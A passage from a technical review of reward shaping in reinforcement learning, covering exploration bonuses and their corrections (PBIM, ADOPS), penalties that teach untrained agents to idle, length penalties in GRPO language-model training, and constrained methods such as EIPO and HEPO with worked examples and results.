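Forbes and colleagues tested both versions in DoorKey, a grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The task reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The bonus is α/n(s), where the visit count n(s) resets each episode. Each table cell gives the millions of training steps before convergence, followed by the average episode length after convergence.

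| Training signal | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 2.95; 35.9 | never converged | never converged |
| Plain bonus | 1.46; 37.3 | 2.88; 60.5 | 6.07; 62.0 |
| PBIM | 2.29; 37.1 | never converged | never converged |
| Normalised PBIM | 1.67; 36.4 | 1.67; 51.8 | 1.26; 51.2 |

The threshold of 1 − γ from the grid example fits these results. In the first setting, α is below the threshold and the plain bonus does little harm. In the other two, α is at least four times the threshold, and agents with the plain bonus take about ten more steps to reach the goal than agents with normalised PBIM. Normalisation matters as much as the guarantee, since PBIM without it failed in both of those settings.

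On a 4-by-50 grid with a cliff along one side, agents trained with normalised PBIM earned significantly more reward than agents trained with no bonus, but none of the agents learned a stable route to the goal.

PBIM fails badly in long episodes because the final charge grows exponentially with episode length. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the legged robot's first step leads to a charge of about 150 at step 500. In Montezuma's Revenge, where an episode can last 4,500 steps, the same bonus can lead to a charge of more than 10¹⁹. When Forbes and colleagues ran PBIM on the game in 2025, with and without normalisation, both agents soon learned to stand still and never earned any task reward.

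Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) avoids the huge penalty by subtracting each bonus after a shorter delay. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, 2024) proves that GRM includes all potential-based shaping. A delay of zero cancels the bonus immediately, and a delay as long as the episode gives PBIM. In Montezuma's Revenge, a delay of one step worked best, but it was still significantly worse than plain RND, both with normalisation (p = 0.009) and without it (p = 0.031). Shortening the delay also removes most of the time in which a bonus could influence the agent.

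### Correcting only the bonuses that mislead

PBIM and GRM remove every long-run effect of the bonus, including the helpful ones. The 2025 method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), changes a bonus only when the bonus would reverse a judgement based on the task reward. EIPO adjusts the bonus's overall weight through a constraint and doesn't guarantee that optimality is preserved.

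ADOPS needs separate value estimates for the task and the bonus. Let V_E and V_I be the values of the current state for the task reward and the bonus under the present policy, and let Q_E be the task value of the action the agent took. If the action earned a bonus F and led to state s′, the method calculates

X = V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′) − F

This is the amount that would make the action's combined value equal to the state's. The correction to the bonus is then

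- min(0, X − ε) if Q_E < V_E
- max(0, X) if Q_E ≥ V_E

where ε is a tiny positive number. Suppose that V_E is 0.5 and V_I is 2, while the action has a Q_E of 0.4, a bonus of 0.3 and a γV_I(s′) of 1.9. The action is worse than average for the task, but its combined value is 2.6, compared with 2.5 for the state. ADOPS lowers the bonus from 0.3 to just under 0.2, so the action looks slightly worse than average again. If the bonus had been 0.1, the combined value would have been 2.4 and ADOPS would have left it alone.

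ADOPS guarantees that, at convergence, the best actions under the combined reward are also the best under the task reward. Unlike PBIM, it does not require episodes to end, and it allows bonuses that depend on later actions. But it assumes that training never settles on a policy when changing one action in one state would be clearly better. The main proof also uses the true values, whereas a real agent has only estimates, which are poor early in training. A variant called ADOPES therefore starts with the uncorrected bonus and gradually introduces the correction.

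In Montezuma's Revenge, with 20 runs per method, ADOPS and ADOPES both beat PIES by a wide margin (p < 0.0001). ADOPES also beat plain RND (p = 0.038), but this is modest evidence from a single game and would not be statistically significant after a standard adjustment for testing three variants. The plain RND agents also used a bonus weight of 1, which Forbes and colleagues suspect is too high because agents with a lower weight learned faster. Plain RND with a better-tuned weight might therefore close some of the gap.

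### What new information is worth

Lidayan and colleagues object that charging back a bonus at the end of an episode makes little sense if the bonus stands for information, since the agent can still use what it learned in the next episode. Their alternative treats learning itself as a decision problem, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Its state consists of the physical state s and the full history h of what the agent has observed. Given a prior, a set of probabilities over the tasks the agent might face, the value of such a state splits into two parts:

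V(s, h) = [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)] + V(s, h₀)

Here h₀ is the history before any learning. The part in brackets is the value of information, the extra return the agent can expect because of what it has learned. The last term is the value of opportunity, how promising the physical state looked from the start. Exploration bonuses stand in for the value of information. Penalties for straining a joint and heuristic terms such as distance to the goal stand in for the value of opportunity.

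A caterpillar illustrates the difference. It can eat from a weed for a reward of 21 per step, or pay 5 to move to a bush that has a 10 per cent chance of giving 150 per step and otherwise gives nothing. With γ = 0.95, staying at the weed forever is worth 420. Trying the bush and returning if it is empty is worth

−5 + 0.95 × 637 ≈ 600

where 637 is the average value of eating at the bush once and then choosing the better plant. Many learning algorithms in effect compare fixed plans and ignore the chance to change course later. To such an algorithm, moving to the bush for good is worth only 280, so the caterpillar stays at the weed. A bonus for trying the bush can make up for the missing value.

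This account explains all three conflicts as differences between novelty and the value of information. Television static, for example, is always new, but observing it can't raise the agent's future task reward. The account also measures bonuses, heuristic terms and penalties in expected task reward, so in principle they have correct relative weights. Calculating those weights requires a realistic prior over tasks, which the designer of a new robot rarely has.

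Lidayan and colleagues also extend potential-based shaping to potentials that depend on the agent's whole history. They prove that this form is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that the best learning algorithm stays the best. For an ordinary agent learning a policy, the potential must also have an upper limit and never fall during training. Such a potential can eventually rise only by a negligible amount, so no policy can gain much by increasing it. In a finite world, the number of different states visited meets both conditions, but the running total of β/√n does not, because it grows without limit.

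They tested the idea in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The task reward is −1 per step for up to 200 steps, so all failed episodes score the same. When the agent earned a reward for its current distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting that reward. Using the distance as an ordinary potential prevented this but didn't speed up learning, possibly because the car lost its reward whenever it rolled back. A potential based on the greatest distance so far in training helped the agent reach the goal sooner, and it still learned to maximise the task reward. The method's weakness is that somebody had to know that distance from the bottom in either direction was worth recording.

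### Guarantees before the first success

All of these guarantees concern policies that are optimal for the task reward. An agent that has never earned that reward has no evidence about which policies are optimal, and a guarantee can hold even if the agent never finds an optimal policy.

Like other potential-based terms, PBIM guides the agent only until the agent's value estimates reflect the final deduction, which cancels the bonus. Forbes and colleagues put the deduction at the end to delay this, but they acknowledge that an agent may learn about it before solving the task. They suggest this is why normalised PBIM was slower than the plain bonus in the first DoorKey setting. An agent that takes longer to reach its first success has more time to learn that the deduction cancels the bonus.

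PIES instead removes the bonus after a set number of episodes. If the bonus disappears after 15,000 episodes but the first success would take 20,000 episodes of exploration, the agent may never succeed. The designer can't know in advance how long the first success will take.

ADOPS relies on comparing the task values of actions, which is uninformative before the first success. If every task value is exactly zero, the method only raises below-average bonuses, and the most novel action still ranks highest. But real estimates are never exactly zero, so small errors determine which actions look bad for the task and lose part of their bonus. ADOPES reduces this problem by applying little correction early on, but the correction follows a fixed schedule, whether or not the agent has succeeded.

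The Montezuma's Revenge experiments are weak evidence about this stage, because success there is rare but possible. According to Burda and colleagues, a randomly moving agent picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps, and ordinary methods reliably score about 2,500. Pitfall! is a closer match for a task with no successes, and RND found no positive reward there.

Until successes arrive, a designer may do better with a plain bonus, adding the correction only once the task values are informative. This choice may overload the legged robot during training. Even a bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged can cause hundreds of overloads before the robot learns to walk gently, because none of the guarantees limits what happens during training.

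## Penalties, and constraints in place of fixed weights

The usual way to discourage joint overloads during training is to penalize them. The largest penalty that still lets the robot learn depends on how often it already succeeds, so a penalty weight that suits the finished policy can stop an untrained one from learning at all.

### The idling trap

Suppose success pays 1, an episode has 100 steps, each active step costs c, and idling costs nothing. An agent that stays active throughout and succeeds with probability p earns on average

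p − 100c

so activity beats idling only if c is below p/100. That limit is 0.01 for a skilled agent that always succeeds and 0.00001 for a beginner that succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

| Cost per active step | Skilled agent | Beginner | Idling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.000005 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | −0.099 | 0 |
| 0.02 | −1 | −1.999 | 0 |

A designer thinking of the finished policy might consider a penalty of 0.001 mild, since the skilled agent keeps 90 per cent of its reward. The beginner would need to raise its success rate a hundredfold, to 10 per cent, before its expected reward from acting exceeded the penalty, and until then training pushes it to do less. Once it idles, it stops making the attempts it could learn from.

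Even a penalty below the limit can mislead the agent, because it applies in every episode, while success is rare. The beginner has a 90 per cent chance of no success in a batch of 100 episodes, and then only the penalty distinguishes one episode from another.

A version of Mountain Car with continuous forces is the best-known example. Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous* lists a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.1 times the squared force at each of up to 999 steps. If an untrained car applies random forces between −1 and 1, the penalties in a failed episode total about 33, so the car has to reach the goal in roughly three episodes out of ten to do better than standing still. *GEP-PG* (2018) calls the reward deceptive until the car first reaches the goal, because applying no force is the best of the policies that fail. The environment's older documentation, *MountainCarContinuous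 v0*, warns that an agent that doesn't find the target soon enough will learn not to move.

In *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019), trained policies either reached the goal or ended up stationary at the bottom of the valley. *Stochastic Policy Gradient Ascent in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2018) avoided the second outcome with a hand-chosen starting policy that already pushed the car in useful directions. That works for a car with one control, but few designers could write down a useful starting gait for a robot with twelve joints.

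A more general remedy is to add the penalty only after the agent has learned the skill. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air–Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) fine-tuned five copies of a robot controller that had learned to climb without an energy penalty, using energy weights of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Average energy for climbing one step fell from 740 joules at weight 0 to 658 at weight 4 and 505 at weight 8. The comparison covers only episodes with the same number of steps climbed, because a robot that climbs less would otherwise look efficient. Reliability fell at the smaller weights, then held steady until the penalty became large. The controller trained at weight 4 cleared both steps in eight of ten trials on the real robot.

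*Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) uses the same order for an electric vehicle. The energy weight is zero for the first four training phases, which cover steering, stopping and recovery, and 0.3 in the fifth. Such a schedule has to fit the task, because a penalty that starts before the first success recreates the trap.

### Answers scored against their group

Language-model training can produce the same trap in a form that a smaller penalty doesn't cure. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to one question, and the training program scores each against the others. An answer's advantage, the number that determines how strongly training encourages it, is

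A = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation)

*DLER* (2025) describes the common practice of making the model more concise by adding a length penalty to the correctness reward before this step. Suppose four answers carry length penalties of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The table gives their advantages when all four are wrong and when the longest is right, first with these penalties and then with penalties a hundred times smaller.

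| Length penalty | All wrong | All wrong, penalties ÷ 100 | Longest right | Longest right, penalties ÷ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.34 | +1.34 | −0.28 | −0.58 |
| 0.2 | +0.45 | +0.45 | −0.57 | −0.58 |
| 0.3 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.85 | −0.58 |
| 0.4 | −1.34 | −1.34 | +1.70 | +1.73 |

When all the answers in a group are wrong, dividing the length penalties by a hundred also divides the standard deviation by a hundred, so the advantages stay the same. A group that would have had no effect without a length penalty therefore trains the model at full strength to write shorter wrong answers, even if the penalty is very small. The effect fades once the penalties are about as small as the tiny constant that programs usually add to the standard deviation. If one answer is correct, the gap between right and wrong determines most of the standard deviation, so a smaller penalty then has a smaller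 effect.

If a model answers correctly once in a thousand attempts, 98 per cent of groups of 16 attempts contain no correct answer, so nearly all of its training only makes its answers shorter.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using groups of 16 answers. One of their rewards gave 1 for a correct answer and subtracted up to 0.3 for length from every answer, correct or not. In the first 400 training steps, accuracy on the MATH-500 test fell from 88.8 to 86.8 per cent, while the average output shrank from 5,553 to 3,279 tokens (words or pieces of words). By step 1,200, accuracy was 68.0 per cent and the average output was 561 tokens. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 competition, which are harder, accuracy fell from 30 per cent to zero.

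Three more runs, with weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 on the length of wrong answers, all collapsed. The run at 0.01 ended at 65.8 per cent, about as badly as the run at 0.10. These results fit the arithmetic, but the formula printed for these runs penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, the opposite of what the paper's analysis assumes. The run with the plain length penalty is therefore the clearer evidence.

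Advantages stay bounded as the wrong answers become similar in length, although Lee and colleagues argue that they grow without limit. By the paper's own formula, two wrong answers of different lengths always have advantages of +1 and −1, and no advantage in a group of 16 can reach 4. The damage comes from advantages that stay large even when the differences in length are trivial. All-wrong groups probably come from the hardest problems. If the model had a 70 per cent chance of solving each problem, 16 wrong answers would turn up about once in 230 million groups. The penalty therefore shortens the model's reasoning on the problems that may need the most reasoning.

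### Charging only for success

If the agent in the 100-step task pays for its active steps only when it succeeds, its average return becomes

p(1 − 100c)

which is positive for every c below 0.01, however small p is. A beginner can then train under the same penalty as an expert. For language models, the equivalent is to apply the length penalty to correct answers only, so that an all-wrong group gives every answer the same reward and has no effect.

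Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, compared this rule with ordinary weighting. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit; only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Giving the length reward only for correct answers changed the balance between correctness and length much more. GDPO, their variant of GRPO, normalises each reward separately within the group before adding them. The table gives results on AIME problems.

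| Length reward | Training method | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| For short correct answers | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| For short correct answers | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Normalising the rewards separately doesn't remove the trap by itself. When every answer in a group is wrong, the correctness advantages are zero, but any difference in the length reward still counts in full. GDPO applies the weights after this step, which should help, but it then rescales the total across the batch. If every answer in the batch is wrong, this rescaling cancels the length weight again, and only the condition on correctness prevents that.

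Applying a length penalty only to correct answers creates a problem when the model does well. Advantages in a group add up to zero, so some answers must fall below average, and a long correct answer can be one of them. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with three correct answers out of six. After the length penalty, their rewards are 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and the advantage of the longest correct answer drops from about 1 to −0.17, so training makes that answer less likely.

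*Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) found that a length reward of this kind began to penalize long correct solutions once more than two thirds of a group was correct. A bonus of up to 0.5 on a base reward of 1 would produce that threshold. If nearly all the correct answers are short and earn 1.5, the group average passes 1 when about two thirds are correct, so a long correct answer, which earns only 1, is below average. Vollmer fixed this with a one-line clamp.

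Wrong answers distort the comparison at low success rates as well. If a correct answer of length ℓ earns 1 − kℓ and a wrong one earns 0, then before division by the standard deviation, the advantage of a correct answer is

(1 − p) − k(ℓ − pL)

where p is the share of correct answers and L is their average length. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) points out that this compares the answer with pL instead of L. If a quarter of the answers are correct and they average 1,000 tokens, the formula charges each correct answer for every token above 250.

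Recent methods therefore compare successful attempts only with one another. *R^2* (2026), which trains models to use fewer image tools, gives efficiency advantages only among correct attempts and adds them to the ordinary advantage for correctness. *VideoTIR* (2026) scores each tool call separately, penalising redundant calls but neither rewarding nor penalising exploratory calls in failed attempts. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) keeps a single normalised reward and calibrates the penalty so that a top-scoring answer of average length doesn't get a negative advantage. Even this calibration can be impossible when the whole group is correct.

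The condition on correctness isn't enough to keep training stable. When Lee and colleagues removed the penalty on wrong answers, one run ended at 84.4 per cent accuracy with 2,255 tokens per answer, but a second run with a different random start collapsed to 59.6 per cent. Groups of correct answers have the same scaling problem as groups of wrong ones, so slight differences in length can dominate. Their remedy, ACOER, compares length with a moving average of recent correct answers. It raises the length weight by 2 per cent at a time while accuracy holds and cuts it by 5 per cent when accuracy falls by more than 2 percentage points. ACOER reached 88.4 per cent accuracy with 2,134 tokens per answer, although accuracy on the hardest fifth of difficulty levels fell from 78.4 to 74.6 per cent.

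If the penalty for overloading joints applied only to successful attempts, the legged robot could overload its joints in failed attempts without being penalized. That may be acceptable in simulation, but on a real robot the motors wear out whether or not the attempt succeeds.

### A limit on cost

In many cases the designer knows how much cost is acceptable and has no idea what weight would achieve it. A constrained formulation takes the acceptable amount as its input. The agent maximises its expected reward J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d, where C(π) is the average cost under policy π and d is the limit. The standard method combines both into a single expression called the Lagrangian,

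J(π) − λ[C(π) − d]

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The policy trains to raise this expression. Since λd doesn't depend on the policy, this amounts to training on the ordinary reward minus λ times the cost. After each update of the policy, the program adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η[C(π) − d])

where η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it.

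This can solve the weighting problem for the legged robot even if no episode succeeds, because the adjustment uses torque measurements, which are available in every episode. With the speed reward of 50 per metre, the walk scored highest only for torque weights between 1.5 and about 2.5. Suppose the designer, who can't know that range, instead sets a torque limit of 45 Nm, with η at 0.01 and λ starting at zero. While the robot gallops at 58 Nm, λ rises by 0.13 per update. After 12 updates it passes 1.5, and the walk then scores higher than the gallop.

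The method has two problems here. The walk peaks at 42 Nm, so λ starts to fall again once the robot walks, and the gallop may return when λ drops below 1.5. The limit also applies to an average, whereas the task reward requires every attempt to stay below 45 Nm. Saving any policy that passes the actual test avoids both problems. The dense reward must also lead to the right behaviour once the limit is in place, as speed does here.

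Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found that fixed weights can fail when an agent must meet several requirements. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time, staying off lava 99 per cent of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99 per cent of the time. They tried every combination of seven penalty weights per requirement. With the marker requirement alone, many weights worked. With the marker and lava requirements, 2 of 49 training runs met both and did well at the main task. With all three requirements, none of 343 runs did.

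They recommend costs that are 1 when a behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The limit is then a frequency, such as lava on at most 1 per cent of steps, so a designer can choose it without first training an agent to find out what costs are typical.

Many projects write down the constrained problem and then keep the multipliers fixed. In *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026), Wang, Jiang and colleagues train a program to choose examples for a language model's prompt. The examples should make the model give a new answer to one question and its paraphrases, while leaving its answers about neighbouring facts unchanged. The reward is 1 for a successful edit, minus a fixed multiple for a failed paraphrase and another for a changed answer about a neighbouring fact. They call the multipliers "fixed hyperparameters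 rather than dual variables updated by ascent", so the method is ordinary reward shaping derived from a constrained problem.

With one model, the method preserved 63.4 per cent of neighbouring facts, compared with 41.0 per cent for the strongest earlier reinforcement-learning method. Edit success rose from 87.1 to 91.1 per cent, so success is common on this task. Training uses GRPO, so when every attempt at an edit fails, only the ratio of the two multipliers matters, and reducing both by the same factor would not weaken the penalties.

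### Multipliers before the first success

An adjustable multiplier can also cause idling, because its update depends only on the cost and not on whether the agent has ever succeeded. If an untrained robot thrashes about at 65 Nm without getting anywhere, λ rises by 0.2 per update and reaches 20 after 100 updates. With λ that high, a walk would score far below lying still, so the robot lies still.

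Unlike a fixed penalty, the multiplier then falls. Lying still uses no torque, so λ drops by 0.45 per update, and after about 40 updates walking is worthwhile again. Recovery is much slower when the limit allows only rare events. Suppose the robot may overload a joint on 1 per cent of steps, and η is 0.1. If it does so on 21 per cent of steps, λ rises by 0.02 per update and reaches 2 after 100 updates. When the robot lies still, λ falls by only 0.001 per update and takes 2,000 updates to return to zero, and if the limit were zero overloads, λ would never fall.

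A multiplier also grows when its constraint requires a behaviour that the agent hasn't discovered. If the designer requires success in at least 80 per cent of attempts, a robot that always fails raises the multiplier by 0.08 per update at the same step size. After 1,000 updates the multiplier is 80, but the policy gets no learning signal from the constraint while the success rate is zero. The first success then has a weight of 80 in training. Roy and colleagues warn that multipliers this large cause very large policy updates and destabilise learning.

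Their remedy is to make all the weights, including the weight on the main reward, add up to 1. Each multiplier becomes

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

where the program adjusts the numbers z₁ to z_K, one per constraint, and a₀ is a constant. The main reward gets whatever is left over. This bounds the updates, but an agent that violates several constraints may have almost no weight left on its main reward, so it makes no progress on the task while it searches for acceptable behaviour.

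*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a way around this called a bootstrap constraint. The designer adds a constraint on the success rate but applies its multiplier to the dense main reward instead of to success. While the robot succeeds too rarely, the weight on the main reward, in this case forward speed, rises and gives it something to learn from immediately. The other constraints keep their limits, whereas some earlier methods relaxed a limit if the agent couldn't meet it in time. The method relies on the dense reward leading towards success, because if that reward favours the wrong movement, failure only increases the weight on that movement.

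Omitting penalties until the robot succeeds is not always an option either. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a four-legged robot trained on its main reward alone tilted by more than 30 degrees and had an estimated 0.85 probability of violating its limits. The paper's method, ROGER, adjusts the penalty weights during training. It violated the limits significantly less often than OL-AUX, which adjusts weights to speed up gains in the main reward. OL-AUX did better than a method that adjusts Lagrange multipliers. The researchers tuned each method's settings by grid search, so adaptive weights did not entirely remove the need for tuning.

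### Protecting the task reward with a constraint

Constraining a penalized quantity requires a numerical limit, such as 45 Nm of torque. Exploration bonuses and heuristic terms usually have no such limit, because their only purpose is to help with the task. The designer can instead constrain task performance, so that these terms may influence the policy as long as task performance doesn't fall.

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to exploration bonuses. Its method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), maximises the task reward plus the bonus while requiring the policy to earn as much task reward as the best policy trained on the task reward alone. That amount is unknown in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on only the task reward and uses it as a stand-in for the best one. The first policy trains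 on the bonus plus (1 + α) times the task reward. The multiplier α rises when the first policy earns less task reward than the second and falls when it earns more.

The two policies take turns collecting data, and both learn from all of it. EIPO switches between them when the current one stops improving its objective, because switching at every iteration left each policy with too little training.

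On 61 Atari games, with RND as the bonus, EIPO had a 65 per cent chance of beating an agent trained on the task reward alone, compared with 49 per cent for plain RND. EIPO also had a 59 per cent chance of beating a version that faded the bonus out on a fixed schedule. In most games α rose over time, but in some it fell, and a fixed schedule can't adjust to such differences. In games where the bonus is most useful, EIPO's average score was about the same as that of RND with a normalised task reward, so its advantage lies mainly in games where a bonus would distract the agent. Results with a different bonus were less consistent.

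EIPO's comparison is weak when the task reward is extremely sparse, because a policy trained only on that reward will probably score zero, which any other policy can match. A policy trained on heuristic terms could be a stronger comparison, since it may occasionally succeed.

### HEPO

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, make this change. Their method, Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO), trains one policy π_H on the heuristic terms alone and another policy π on task and heuristics together. With J for the expected task return and H for the expected heuristic return, the problem is to maximise

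J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

The Lagrangian, with a multiplier α that can't be negative, is

J(π) + H(π) + α[J(π) − J(π_H)]

Collecting the terms in J(π) gives

(1 + α)J(π) + H(π) − αJ(π_H)

The last term doesn't depend on π, so π can ignore it. What remains is the expected return from a reward of

(1 + α)r + h

at each step, where r is the task reward and h the heuristic reward. Any standard algorithm can train on it. The derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to α is J(π) − J(π_H), and since the program minimises over α, it steps the other way:

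α ← max(0, α − η[J(π) − J(π_H)])

If π succeeds in 20 per cent of attempts and π_H in 50 per cent, α rises, and so does the weight on the task reward. Once π outperforms π_H, α falls, but never below zero, so the weight on the task reward is always at least its original value of 1.

Each policy collects half of the episodes in every iteration, and both train on all of them, with a correction for the difference between the policies. HEPO therefore uses no more data than ordinary PPO, though it keeps two policies in memory. It estimates the gap in task return from learned values and takes the median of the last eight estimates, because single estimates made α unstable.

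Lee, Hong and Agrawal tested HEPO on nine tasks from the IsaacGym robot simulator and twenty in which two robot hands manipulate objects. In 24 of these 29 tasks, the task reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. In the others, it measures progress or how well the robot follows commands. They ran each method five times and compared HEPO with PPO trained on the heuristics only, on the task reward only and on a plain sum of both. The other three baselines were EIPO; HuRL, which follows a schedule to reduce the heuristics' influence; and a potential-based version of the heuristics.

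HEPO was the only method that reliably beat the heuristics-only policy, with a 62 per cent chance of doing better. The plain sum did slightly worse than the heuristics alone. EIPO and HuRL did better than the task reward alone, but potential-based shaping did not. In separate tests on three of the tasks, HEPO did worse when its comparison policy was trained on the task reward, as in EIPO.

They interpret the poor result for potential-based shaping as a sign that policy invariance rarely holds in practice, but the experiment doesn't support so broad a claim. It used the heuristic reward as the potential, which would reward the legged robot for accelerating instead of for the distance it has covered. Some of these heuristics also penalize actions, whereas the theorem requires a potential that depends only on the state. A potential designed for the purpose might have done better, although the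 experiment does show that designers can't simply use an existing heuristic as the potential.

In a second study, twelve graduate students with varying experience wrote heuristic rewards for training a robot arm to open a cabinet. Half developed their rewards with HEPO and half with PPO, so that the rewards would not all suit one method. The researchers then trained both methods on all twelve rewards. In the table, a score of 1 equals PPO's performance with the simulator's original, heavily engineered heuristics, and the averages leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs.

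| Training method | Average task return | Chance of beating heuristics only |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristics only (PPO) | 0.44 | – |
| HuRL | 0.00 | 33% |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.00 | 22% |
| HEPO | 0.94 | 73% |

HEPO did significantly better than PPO on nine of the twelve rewards. Some of the rewards had badly chosen weights, such as an action penalty weighted 1 instead of the original 7.5. Two had the wrong sign on a distance term and rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. The results would be more convincing if the table included a baseline trained on a plain sum of the task and heuristic rewards, since HEPO had access to the task reward and PPO did not. The study also covers only one task.

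### If neither policy ever succeeds

HEPO can correct a misleading heuristic only if one of its policies earns some task reward. If both always fail, J(π) and J(π_H) are both zero, so the constraint holds and α stays at its starting value of zero. Raising α wouldn't help, because the task reward r is always zero and the reward (1 + α)r + h equals h for any α, so HEPO trains on the heuristics alone.

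EIPO has the same difficulty, although one of its experiments appears to contradict this. In a small maze with a distracting corridor, α fell for about the first half million steps, before the average task return had begun to rise. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate shift towards exploration. But the update rule should leave α unchanged while both policies score exactly zero. Errors in the estimated values could have moved it, or the mixed policy may have found the reward early in a few of the five runs.

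The constraint can have no effect even when the policy could succeed at the task. Suppose the legged robot's only heuristic is the reward of 50 per metre. The heuristic policy learns to gallop, which breaks the torque limit, so J(π_H) is zero. For the other policy, galloping earns 130 and walking earns 106. Both gaits satisfy the constraint, since neither scores below zero on the task. HEPO therefore favours galloping, and nothing raises α. If the policy walks for a while, it outperforms π_H, which can only lower α.

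Adding a torque penalty with a weight of 2 lets the heuristic policy learn to walk and succeed every time, and the constraint then requires the other policy to succeed as often. But choosing that weight in advance is the problem the designer needs to solve.

The benchmarks leave out the case where the heuristics never lead to success, since they divide each score by the heuristics-only policy's margin over a random one, and that calculation fails there. Across the students' twelve rewards, HEPO's performance correlated at 0.9 with that of the heuristics alone. HEPO's strongest result on a task with rare reward, in Montezuma's Revenge, fits the same pattern, because the heuristic it used, RND, finds rewards in that game without a constraint. HEPO matched the level that RND reaches after two billion frames in a fifth of the time.

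## Learning the weights with two nested loops

Most designers set their weights by hand. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey in which 22 of 24 experts had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Booth and colleagues also tested how well trial and error works, and their results help explain why several groups have tried using a second learning algorithm to set the weights.

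### What trial and error finds

The test task, Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. The task score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

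Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' accumulated task scores. When they changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the functions again, the rankings were almost unrelated. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates. Each score averaged only ten training runs, so chance probably explains part of the disagreement, but it doesn't explain the largest gaps. Over 1,000 further runs, one reward function averaged about 13,000 points with a discount factor of 0.99 and 94,000 with 0.8.

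Thirty people with experience of reinforcement learning were also given an hour to train the best agent they could. Nearly all added shaping, although the available algorithms could learn from the task score alone. Sixteen submitted a reward function whose optimal policy was wrong when the food and water were far apart. The usual mistake was to score each condition by how good it seemed, without adding up what the agent would collect over an episode. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy was then to stay at the water and drink forever.

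Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked for the easier layouts, 15 had discarded one that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, which is a little harsh, since a participant may have chosen the best function for the algorithm they were using. But it means that a designer who copies weights from a published robot and changes the learning algorithm has little reason to expect the weights to work.

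### The bi-level problem

If good weights depend on the learner, their definition has to include the learner. In 2009, Singh, Lewis and Barto defined the optimal reward function as the one that leads a given agent to the highest expected task score when the agent learns from it. This function can differ from the task reward because real agents have limited time and imperfect models of the world. In 2010, Sorg, Singh and Lewis introduced a method that improves the reward by gradient ascent.

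For shaped rewards, the definition becomes a *bi-level optimisation* problem. Let J(θ) be the expected task return of a policy with parameters θ, and let G(θ, w) be its expected return under the shaped reward with weights w. The problem is to

maximise J(θ\*(w)) over w, where θ\*(w) maximises G(θ, w) over θ

The inner loop trains the policy on the shaped reward, and the outer loop changes the weights to raise the task return. A designer who tunes the weights by hand is doing the outer loop's job slowly.

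An automatic outer loop needs to know how the task return responds to the weights. By the chain rule,

dJ/dw = ∂J/∂θ · dθ\*/dw

The first factor is an ordinary policy gradient. The second describes how the fully trained policy would change if the weights had been slightly different. Retraining with each weight nudged in turn would answer that, at the price of an extra training run per weight. The implicit function theorem gives the answer from a single run. At the inner optimum,

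∂G/∂θ = 0

This stays true when w changes, because θ\* moves along with it. The total derivative of the left-hand side with respect to w is therefore zero as well:

∂²G/∂θ² · dθ\*/dw + ∂²G/∂θ∂w = 0

Rearranging gives

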